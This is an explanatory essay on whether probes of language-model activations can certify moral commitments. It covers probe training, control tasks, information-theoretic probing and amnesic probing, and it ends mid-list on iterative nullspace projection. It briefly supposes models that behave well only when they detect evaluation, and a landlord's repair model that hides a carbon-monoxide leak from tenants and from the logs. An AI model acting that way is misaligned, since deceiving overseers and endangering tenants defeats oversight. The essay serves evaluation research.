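# Can probes of internal representations certify a model's moral commitments?

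## What a probe measures and what a moral commitment would be

A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, to predict some property of that text. The early probes of the 2010s predicted grammatical features and sentence length. Researchers have since built probes for harm, fairness, betrayal and other morally relevant categories, many of which are more than 90% accurate. Some people now propose treating these predictions as evidence of what a model values, and offering that evidence to others as a reason to trust the model.

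A model may behave well only because something in the prompt marks the situation as a test. Its outputs alone will not reveal this, which is why looking inside the model is appealing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists this problem among the basic limits of behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs and actions.

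### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer layer does two things at each position in the text. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the result. The layer adds both outputs to the list it received. Barez and colleagues write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

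h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where ℓ is the layer and h′ is the list after attention has made its addition. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one position an activation. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, so a sentence of eight tokens produces 128 activations, or about 262,000 numbers. Single numbers often respond to several unrelated concepts. A probe therefore takes a weighted sum over all the numbers in an activation.

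### A harm probe worked by hand

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, and it outputs a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation h, each multiplied by its weight in w. People supply the labels, say 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model, to reduce a penalty of −log p on harmful examples and −log(1 − p) on harmless ones.

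Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 2,048, and the training set held two sentences. "He poisoned the well" produces the activation (3, 1) and has label 1. "He painted the well" produces (1, 3) and has label 0. Training starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every sentence gets p = 0.5. A training step of size 1 multiplies each activation by its label minus p and adds the results to w. The new w is 0.5·(3, 1) − 0.5·(1, 3) = (1, −1), while b stays at 0 because the two errors cancel. The poisoning sentence now scores 2, which the sigmoid turns into p = 0.88, and the painting sentence scores −2, which becomes p = 0.12. Real training repeats such steps many times.

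Success on those two sentences is worth nothing, since training used them. What counts is performance on held-out examples:

| Held-out sentence | Label | Activation | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She drugged his drink | harm | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| He mocked the boy's stammer | harm | (2, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |
| The surgeon cut into her chest | no harm | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| She stirred his drink | no harm | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |

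With a cut-off at p = 0.5, the probe classifies two of the four examples correctly, an accuracy of 50%. The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe ranks only one of the four such pairs incorrectly, the mockery and the surgeon, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

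The weights also define a direction in activation space, called the probe direction, and only an activation's position along it affects the score. Adding (5, 5) to any activation in the table does not change its score, because it adds 5 − 5 = 0 to the score.

Held-out data matters even more for full-size probes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral categories, each with 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences. A probe with so many more adjustable numbers than training sentences can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if those labels were assigned at random.

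### The choices behind a reading

Building a probe requires choosing which layer to read and how to combine the many positions in a text. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four common ways of turning many positions into one input: the average, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which they picked by cross-validation (comparing results on rotating held-out portions of the training data). Probes that took in every token did best, and the last-token probe did consistently poorly. Reading something other than the residual stream can also improve results. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust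 Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes on the separate outputs of the attention modules and MLPs beat residual-stream probes by 7% to 12% on a logarithmic version of AUROC.

A low score is also only weak evidence that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear probes did.

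A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On test data, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless conversations triggered an alarm, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, then in a million conversations the probe would detect 4,300 high-stakes ones and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

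### Five claims in one reading

Suppose a model manages repairs for a landlord. It receives a message saying that the boiler in flat 4 is leaking carbon monoxide and that a new one costs £2,000. A harm probe on the model's activations gives p = 0.97. This result could be taken to support at least five different claims.

1. Presence: the message contains moral content, since it describes a danger to the tenants.
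2. Decodability: a probe can predict that content from the activations, on examples outside its training set.
3. Use: the model's output causally depends on the information. Without it, the reply would be different.
4. Governance: the danger counts against leaving the boiler alone, and the model orders the repair for that reason.
5. Commitment: the model would still order the repair if the landlord had promised it a reward for low spending and nobody read the logs.

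The probe reading directly supports decodability and nothing further down the list. Even decodability needs careful interpretation, because a probe can succeed by using information already present in the input. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson tested probes on OLMo-2 1B with 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy averaged 96% across the layers, but a classifier given only the words, without a language model, reached 86%, so vocabulary accounted for most of the probes' success. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose that a network has learned a representation only if an equally simple function of the raw input could not have produced it.

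On harder sentences, the probe passes something close to that test. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs in which context gives a mild word its moral weight, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The probe, trained on three types of sentence construction, scored 85% on a fourth that shared almost no contrast words with them, against 60% for the word-only classifier. So a small model does compute something about the moral character of a situation, beyond spotting loaded words. The finding concerns whether moral concepts can be decoded from the model's representations.

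A probe can find information in a model without showing that the model uses it, because a model can contain information that its later layers never use. Barez and colleagues describe such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. They approve of probes for establishing that a property is present and for generating hypotheses, but they list "Evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" as an inappropriate use. To establish that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting it and checking whether the output changes.

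But a model can use a representation of harm without being governed by a commitment to avoid harm. If the repair model's only aim were to save the landlord money, an accurate representation of harm would help it do so. The model could predict that tenants with headaches will ring the council, write them a reassuring message, and keep the leak out of the monthly summary. Deleting the harm information would change all of this behaviour, so the model does use it, but against the tenants. Similarly, a human poisoner needs to know which doses are harmful.

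A toy formula shows where the difference lies. Suppose the model ranks its options by

U = r − k·s

where r is the money an option saves, s is the harm it does to the tenants, and k is the weight that harm carries. A perfect harm probe recovers s. The model's moral character, such as it is, lies in k. If k is positive, harm counts against an option; if k is zero, harm is one more fact about the world; if k is negative, the model seeks harm out. Two models could share their first twenty layers and differ only in the later ones. A probe at layer 20 would then give the same reading for both, to the last decimal, while their values of k had opposite signs.

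The size of k matters as well as its sign. If leaving the leak counts as s = 1 and k is 500, in pounds, the model pays for any repair under £500 but refuses to pay for the £2,000 boiler. An evaluator who tests only repairs under £500 cannot distinguish this model from one with k = 50,000. k might also drop to zero when the logs are off. Real models may not contain anything as simple as k, but a claim that a model has a moral commitment is a claim about whatever plays that role.

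Philosophers have long made a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue, such as honesty, as a well-entrenched disposition. Someone who deals honestly because it is good policy, or from fear of exposure, does not yet have the virtue. The first person stops when honesty is no longer useful, and the second when nobody is watching. A moral commitment must hold in both situations, so it is defined here as a stable disposition to let a moral consideration govern choices across situations, including when nobody is watching and when acting on it is against one's interests. This definition requires less than virtue, which also involves feeling and perception, and it does not require perfection. *Virtue Ethics* allows that fairly virtuous people have blind spots, and that an honest person may treat "That would be a lie" as a strong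 reason but not an overriding one. It also calls it reckless to credit anyone with a virtue on the basis of one action, or even a series of similar actions. At least as much caution is needed before crediting a model with a moral commitment on the basis of a test set of 240 similar sentence pairs.

### Concepts and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as *harm*, from propositions, such as *the tenants come to harm*, and both from attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or merely supposing them. A probe reading that shows the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't show whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition the model represents, we still need to know its attitude to it, because believing that a war has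 broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

The argument about commitment needs only a distinction between how a system represents the world and what it steers towards. It is fair to object that language models have no beliefs or desires, perhaps because they have no minds, but Chalmers avoids this problem by using what he calls generalised attitudes. A thermostat, for example, has a representation of the current temperature and a target temperature, and we can tell them apart without settling whether thermostats think.

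Probes do much better at detecting what a model represents. Chalmers's example is a network that Kenneth Li and co-workers trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes to predict from its activations whether, say, a black tile lay on square e4. They then altered the activations to match a white tile there, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. Since the probes could decode the tile's color and the network used that information to choose moves, there is a decent case that the network has something like a belief about e4. The researchers could train these probes because they knew the true state of the board and could label every example with it. We have no such labels for goals. To train a probe for "this model opposes harm", one would need cases in which somebody already knew whether the model did, which is what the probe is supposed to find out. Chalmers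 therefore concludes that probing applies to belief-like attitudes and does not obviously extend to goals.

Researchers can also label a probe's training data by the model's conduct instead of by the text it reads. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model's own response was harmful, as scored by a judge, and another to predict whether the model had described itself as misaligned. The harmful-response probe comes closer to measuring what governs the model's behaviour than any probe for harmful content could. But its labels come from behaviour during an evaluation, so they would be misleading for a model that behaves well only when evaluated.

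Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which can be inactive. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would show up in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. A commitment is dispositional, but a probe samples activations, one text at a time. At best, it detects a commitment while that commitment is active, and only in the situations someone chose to test.

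Finding more detailed moral representations does not establish a moral commitment, which would show in how the model resolves a conflict between moral considerations. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. These probes averaged 94% accuracy. Their directions partly combined the directions for the two moral categories in conflict, but much of what they captured was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the tension but not a resolution of it.

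Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found a similar difference between judgment and choice in humans, which they summarized in their title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. A later article, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, suggests as one explanation that psychopathic individuals can tell right from wrong but lack sufficient motivation to act on it. The analogy is loose, since language models aren't assumed to have the psychology of psychopaths, but it does show that a mind can judge one way and choose another.

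### What certifying adds to measuring

A certificate is different from a measurement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for product testing, defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that the object fulfils specified requirements, which are requirements that someone has stated. Attestation, in the standard's wording as Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces it, means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that fulfilment "has been demonstrated". Certification is attestation by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Developers who vouch for their own model are making a declaration, which does not become a certificate if they hire a consultant whom they control.

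To certify a model's moral commitments, someone would first have to state the claim being certified. A test can settle the claim that "the probe separates harmful from harmless sentences at layer 7", but "the model will not trade tenants' safety for money" is a claim about future conduct. ISO/IEC uses "verification" for confirming claims about results already obtained and "validation" for confirming claims about an intended future use. Held-out accuracy verifies the claim about layer 7. The dispute is over whether it helps at all to validate the claim about tenants.

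A certificate must also specify the version of the weights, the kinds of text and the layer it covers. Further training changes the weights, so an earlier evaluation no longer describes the model in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI companies state a level of assurance, so that readers can see how confident the auditors are and which assumptions remain untested. Someone must also be answerable for the certificate. A signature alone does not settle this, since the standard notes that an attestation does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

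The hardest item to supply is a known error rate. For decodability, this only takes enough examples. The six moral probes described above had 16 test sentences each, and a perfect score on 16 independent sentences is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true error rate of 17%. A few thousand sentences would solve this problem. More sentences would not help for commitment, because an error rate is how often a method gets known cases wrong, and there is no collection of models whose moral commitments anyone knows. The nearest substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a particular trait so that they can check a detection method against the truth.

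## Control tasks and whether the probe does the work

A probe can be accurate for two reasons. The activations may already separate the categories, so that training only has to locate the boundary between them. Or the probe may use the activations only to identify the input word, and then apply a label memorised from training. In the second case, we learn little about the model from the probe's accuracy, so this possibility is worth ruling out before building a model organism. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for it by training the same probe on meaningless labels and measuring how well it does. Barez and colleagues now put this check first among their standards for probing research.

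### Random labels, fixed for each word

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks rather than transformers. They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. The first task was part-of-speech tagging, which means predicting which of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, a word has in its sentence.

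The control task has the same inputs and the same 45 possible outputs. But each word in the vocabulary receives one random tag, drawn in the proportions of the real data, and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might become a preposition in every sentence, and "ran" a plural noun. If C(v) is the random tag for word v, the control labels for the sentence x₁, …, x_T are C(x₁), …, C(x_T). The score that matters is the difference:

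selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The second task was dependency edge prediction, or finding the word that grammatically governs a given word, as "barked" governs "dog" in "the dog barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, so the control randomly assigned each vocabulary word to point to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

All numbers below are percentages for probes with default settings. The linear probe becomes "bilinear" on the second task because it takes pairs of words as input.

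| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe's selectivity, but its table has that number for a version trained with dropout.)

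The three probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the choice between them matters because they differ on the control task. The MLPs learned nonsense tags almost as well as real ones, while the linear probe got 71% of the nonsense tags right. Shrinking the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and twelve points on the control, which raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way of constraining probes, lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on part-of-speech tagging.

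The control labels have to be random, because a model might well encode labels that followed grammar or meaning, and the probe's accuracy could then reflect what the model encodes. They also have to be consistent, with each word keeping the same label throughout. A probe that memorises labels will then succeed on every test word that also appeared in training, so the control can detect memorisation. If "well" got a new random label at each appearance, even a probe with unlimited capacity to memorise would do no better than chance on new occurrences. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a control with inconsistent labels like these. Its probes sorted activations from 13 models into three classes with 69% to 91% accuracy, and after a full shuffle of the labels they averaged 33.2%, which is chance. That is good evidence against a leak between training and test data, but not against memorised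 shortcuts.

Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). The one-layer MLP was slightly more accurate on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors (97.1%) than on the trained second layer (97.0%), but its selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained network, compared with 8.8 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is easy to read from the untrained network and from the first layer, and that a probe can get most parts of speech right from word identity alone.

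### Three replies

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that a good probe should be simple. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which seeing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing R, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average −log p penalty can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that penalty from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the most accurate probe, however complex. They write that it is a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

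They then reach an awkward conclusion, that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The model computes its activations from the sentence, and two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so an ideal probe could work back to the sentence. Likewise, an ideal probe could recover all the information a sentence contains about harm from an untrained network's activations, or even from an encrypted copy of the text.

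If that is right, "the information is present" is close to an empty claim, and the interesting property is how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and ask for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Their measurements also support this view. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Representations from BERT, an early transformer, reduce it to 0.23 bits, while those from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, reduce it to 0.39. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. Ease of extraction also matters more for a moral certificate, since a model's later layers have limited capacity and can't act on a pattern that only an ideal decoder would find.

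Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. They also question why memorisation should be penalised, since learning a language consists partly of memorising words. This is a fair point about grammar, but it has less force for morality, where we want to exclude a probe that has memorised words like "poisoned" and "betrayed". The disagreement over baselines is narrower than it looks, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

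*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives a workable definition of ease of extraction. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. The measure is how many bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. With the harm probe from the previous section, the label for "She drugged his drink" (p = 0.95) takes 0.07 bits, and the label for the mocked stammer (p = 0.27) takes 1.9.

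Bob also needs the probe, and that has a cost too. In the "online" version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to compress the next portion, and they retrain and repeat until all the labels are across. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next portion of labels | their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probe after i rounds of training. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe becomes good early and most labels are cheap. Arbitrary labels stay expensive for longer, even if the final probe is accurate.

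Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large MLP. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), which makes selectivity negative, but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Code length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not, so researchers don't have to search for a suitably weak probe.

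The third reply is an objection to an assumption behind control tasks. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, without a separate classifier. They put trainable vectors in front of the input and trained only these vectors, so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. They compared this method with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Always guessing the most common tag scores 12.58%.

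| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the comparison with random weights, since it learns almost nothing about parts of speech from an untrained model. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If that were true, the control score should be about the same whichever network is probed, but replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered it from 74% to 8% for prompting and from 70% to 46% for the MLP. Success on the control therefore also depends on the representation,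 in particular on how easily the method can tell words apart.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives convincing evidence that changes how selectivity scores should be read. It reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure. These properties depend more on context than on the word, while the control task requires only word identity, which is very easy to read from the residual stream. The control was therefore the easier task, and negative selectivity does not show that a property is missing. Similarly, if a probe scores 97% on the real task and 71% on the control, we cannot conclude that the model supplied 26 points and the probe supplied the rest. An untrained copy of the model is a useful second baseline because it removes whatever the model learned while keeping the probe's capacity the same.

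### Controls for something other than words

Besides word identity, a probe can use a token's position as a shortcut, which was a concern in a November 2026 study of chain-of-thought prompting. This prompting makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and each token it writes has its own activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single activations from such a chain into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks.

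But activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could exploit this by working out where in the chain an activation came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two control probes:

- The origin control gives all activations at one position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by reading position.
- The within-position control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but the question to which a success belongs becomes random.

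For LLaMA, selectivity, now measured as a difference in AUROC, averaged 0.221 against the origin control and 0.284 against the within-position control. For Qwen, the averages were 0.197 and 0.263. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result on average. But Qwen's probe failed on a set of questions about causal judgement, with an AUROC of 0.52 and an origin selectivity of −0.02. Neither control would detect a probe that relied on which word the model was writing at the time, so the result is evidence only against reliance on position.

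A control task of this type also requires the items whose labels the probe can memorise to appear again in the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply when the training and test sets have no words in common, since memorised labels are then useless at test time. *Geometrically Disentangling* computed selectivity for tasks about short word sequences, with different sequences in training and test. The control probe did worse than a constant guess, and selectivity came out higher than the real probe's own score. Moral probes are usually tested on new sentences, so their control labels need to be based on something those sentences share with the training sentences.

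### Six moral probes and 64 sentences

Reblitz-Richardson's probes are based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe's 64 training sentences formed 32 pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. With only 64 points in 2,048 dimensions, a probe can fit even random labels.

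Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, can be labelled with 0s and 1s in eight ways, and for each one a straight line can separate the 0s from the 1s. A line can't do this for every labelling of four points. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. In general, a linear probe with a constant term can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, as long as the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment. With 2,048 dimensions, the limit is 2,049 points.

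Sixty-four is nowhere near that. Stack the training activations as the rows of a matrix X, write the desired scores as a list y of +1s and −1s, and look for weights w with

Xw = y

Fitting the linear probe means solving 64 equations, one per sentence, in 2,048 unknowns, one per probe weight. If no sentence's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible labellings of the sentences. The probe can then fit arbitrary labels as perfectly as moral ones, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the model represents a moral distinction.

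All six probes reached 100% on the held-out sentences at one layer or another. The probes' capacity alone can't explain this, because when Reblitz-Richardson ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the model, they averaged 51%. They averaged 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. So the model's training supplies something that the probe doesn't. However, four of the six probes already scored 100% at the first of the 16 layers, where the model has done little processing of context. This suggests that much of what training supplies is information about which words resemble each other.

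The perfect scores are also imprecise, since each rests on 16 test sentences. The 17% error rate given earlier was a one-sided limit, from p¹⁶ = 0.05. The exact two-sided 95% interval extends down to the accuracy p at which a perfect run would happen 2.5% of the time:

p¹⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.794

The true accuracy could therefore be as low as 79%. The 16 sentences form only eight pairs. If the two sentences in a pair always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be eight and the lower limit would drop to 63%. Raising the lower limit to 99% would take 368 independent sentences without an error.

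Picking the best of 16 layers inflates the scores further. A probe with a true accuracy of 90% gets 16 out of 16 about 19% of the time. If the layers were independent, probes with that accuracy would get a perfect score on at least one layer 96% of the time. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real figure is lower, but a perfect score on the best layer is still unsurprising. Reblitz-Richardson takes these scores to mean only "easily decodable" and bases the paper's claims on the probe directions instead.

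Those claims use the cosine between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The six moral directions had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26, so they differ but have something in common. To test whether any six probes would show this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, with the same number of pairs and the same method. Their mean pairwise cosine was 0.013. These non-moral probes also all peaked at 100% accuracy, with tense as easy to decode as betrayal, which is another reason to give accuracy little weight.

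The battery rules out the possibility that the method creates a common component by itself. It is a weaker test of whether that component is moral, because tense and topic have no particular reason to resemble each other, whereas betrayal, cruelty and degradation are all upsetting. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the study lacks a control for emotional salience. That would require a second battery of emotionally charged but morally neutral sentences, about a house fire, a diagnosis or a lost dog for example, each paired with an emotionally neutral version. If the directions from those pairs also had a mean cosine near 0.26, the "moral" component might just be emotional charge.

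Two further results show that the directions and cut-offs depend on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions on OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated independently. The old and new directions for the same moral category had cosines between 0.07 (authority) and 0.21 (liberty), whereas directions for different categories, computed by the same method from the original sentences, had a mean cosine of about 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive agreement as a sign that the directions are not mere artefacts of one dataset, and estimates from five vignettes per category are noisy. Even so, the dataset affected the directions more than the moral category did. Probes trained on plain statements also transferred badly to dilemmas told as short narratives, with 61% accuracy on the 1B model and 54% on the 7B. The directions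 still ranked the moral text above its neutral twin in more than 90% of pairs, but the scores had shifted with the style of writing, so the old cut-off was in the wrong place. A certificate that relied on an alarm at p = 0.5 would therefore fail even though the direction was sound.

### A control task for a harm probe

Reblitz-Richardson's battery compares real concepts with each other. A control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense would use arbitrary labels for a feature that recurs across sentences, such as topic, template or keyword. In the examples below, labels were assigned by coin toss. Hospitals, the passive voice and the verb "bathed" got label 1, while kitchens, the active voice and the verbs "poisoned" and "stirred" got label 0.

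| Sentence | Harm | Topic control | Template control | Keyword control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse poisoned the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse bathed the patient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The soup was poisoned by the cook | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The soup was stirred by the cook | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a topic control, a researcher can take 40 topics with 50 sentences each, half of them harmful, and give label 1 to every sentence in 20 randomly chosen topics. The researcher trains the probe on 30 sentences from each topic and tests it on the other 20 from each, using the same layer, probe and settings as for harm, then repeats this with new random draws and averages the scores. If the harm probe scores 91% and the topic control 88%, the probe is flexible enough to learn 40 arbitrary facts about topics. If harmful sentences also cluster in certain topics, the harm probe could have reached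 91% by learning which topics those are. A topic control score of 55% would make this explanation much less plausible. With 800 test sentences, a gap of about three points is the smallest that clearly exceeds sampling noise.

A random split of many groups is very unlikely to match anything the model encodes. Forty topics, for example, can be split in half in about 138 billion ways. With only two templates, the "arbitrary" label in the table just separates active from passive voice. That is a real grammatical property, so a high score on it would not be a sign of memorisation.

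When there are only a few templates, a better control adapts the within-position control by shuffling the true harm labels inside each template. Suppose four templates are equally common, and 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their sentences are harmful. A probe that detects only the template, and guesses the more common label for each, is right 70% of the time on both the true and the shuffled labels. A harm probe with 72% accuracy would then have a selectivity of two points. The risk that a probe relies on the template is realistic, since ethics probes can fail when someone paraphrases the case.

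The keyword control is closest to the original. In sentences such as "She betrayed the woman", the verb alone determines both the real label and the random one. A higher score on the real labels therefore shows that the model represents harmful verbs similarly, which is knowledge about words. Testing for more than that requires sentences whose moral label depends on context, like the earlier "protect" and "humiliate" pairs. The word-only classifier is also useful, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a finer version, trained on sequences of three to five characters.

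Control tasks with arbitrary labels cannot expose a probe that detects emotional charge instead of harm. Models probably encode emotional charge, so such a probe would have excellent selectivity. Only test sentences in which emotional charge and harm don't match can reveal the problem, such as one about a fire that kills a family's dog and one about a cheerful adviser who tells a pensioner that a worthless fund is safe.

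A harm probe that passed all of this would show that information about harm can be decoded from the model, but not that the model uses it. The linear probe's 26 points of selectivity on ELMo's first layer would be the same if nothing later in ELMo depended on part of speech. A vector can also steer a model even when the relevant information fails the test for decodability. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, an MLP probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. The control probe did as well or better in every model, so the paper counts the colour information as not decodable, even though it reports that the vector steers the model.

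Reblitz-Richardson also made a first attempt at the causal question. Deleting one foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B changed the model's continuations of text about that foundation in particular. But Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with deleting a random direction, so it is impossible to know how much of the change had to do with morality.

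## Amnesic probing and whether the output changes

Reblitz-Richardson deleted a direction and watched the output, which is a form of amnesic probing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to test whether BERT predicts words using the grammatical information it contains. They removed one property at a time from BERT's activations, let the model finish its computation, and counted how many words it still predicted correctly. If the model relies on a property, removing it should make the predictions worse.

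### Removing a property step by step

To remove what a linear probe reads, subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe direction w. If w has length 1, the new activation is

h̃ = h − (w·h)w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along w is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting this component gives the new activation (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which scores 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0 along w. The same subtraction gives every other activation a score of 0, so scores along w no longer distinguish them. The operation is a projection onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of activations that score 0.

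One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. A property with 12 possible values gives 12 directions.
2. Project all the activations onto the nullspace of those directions.
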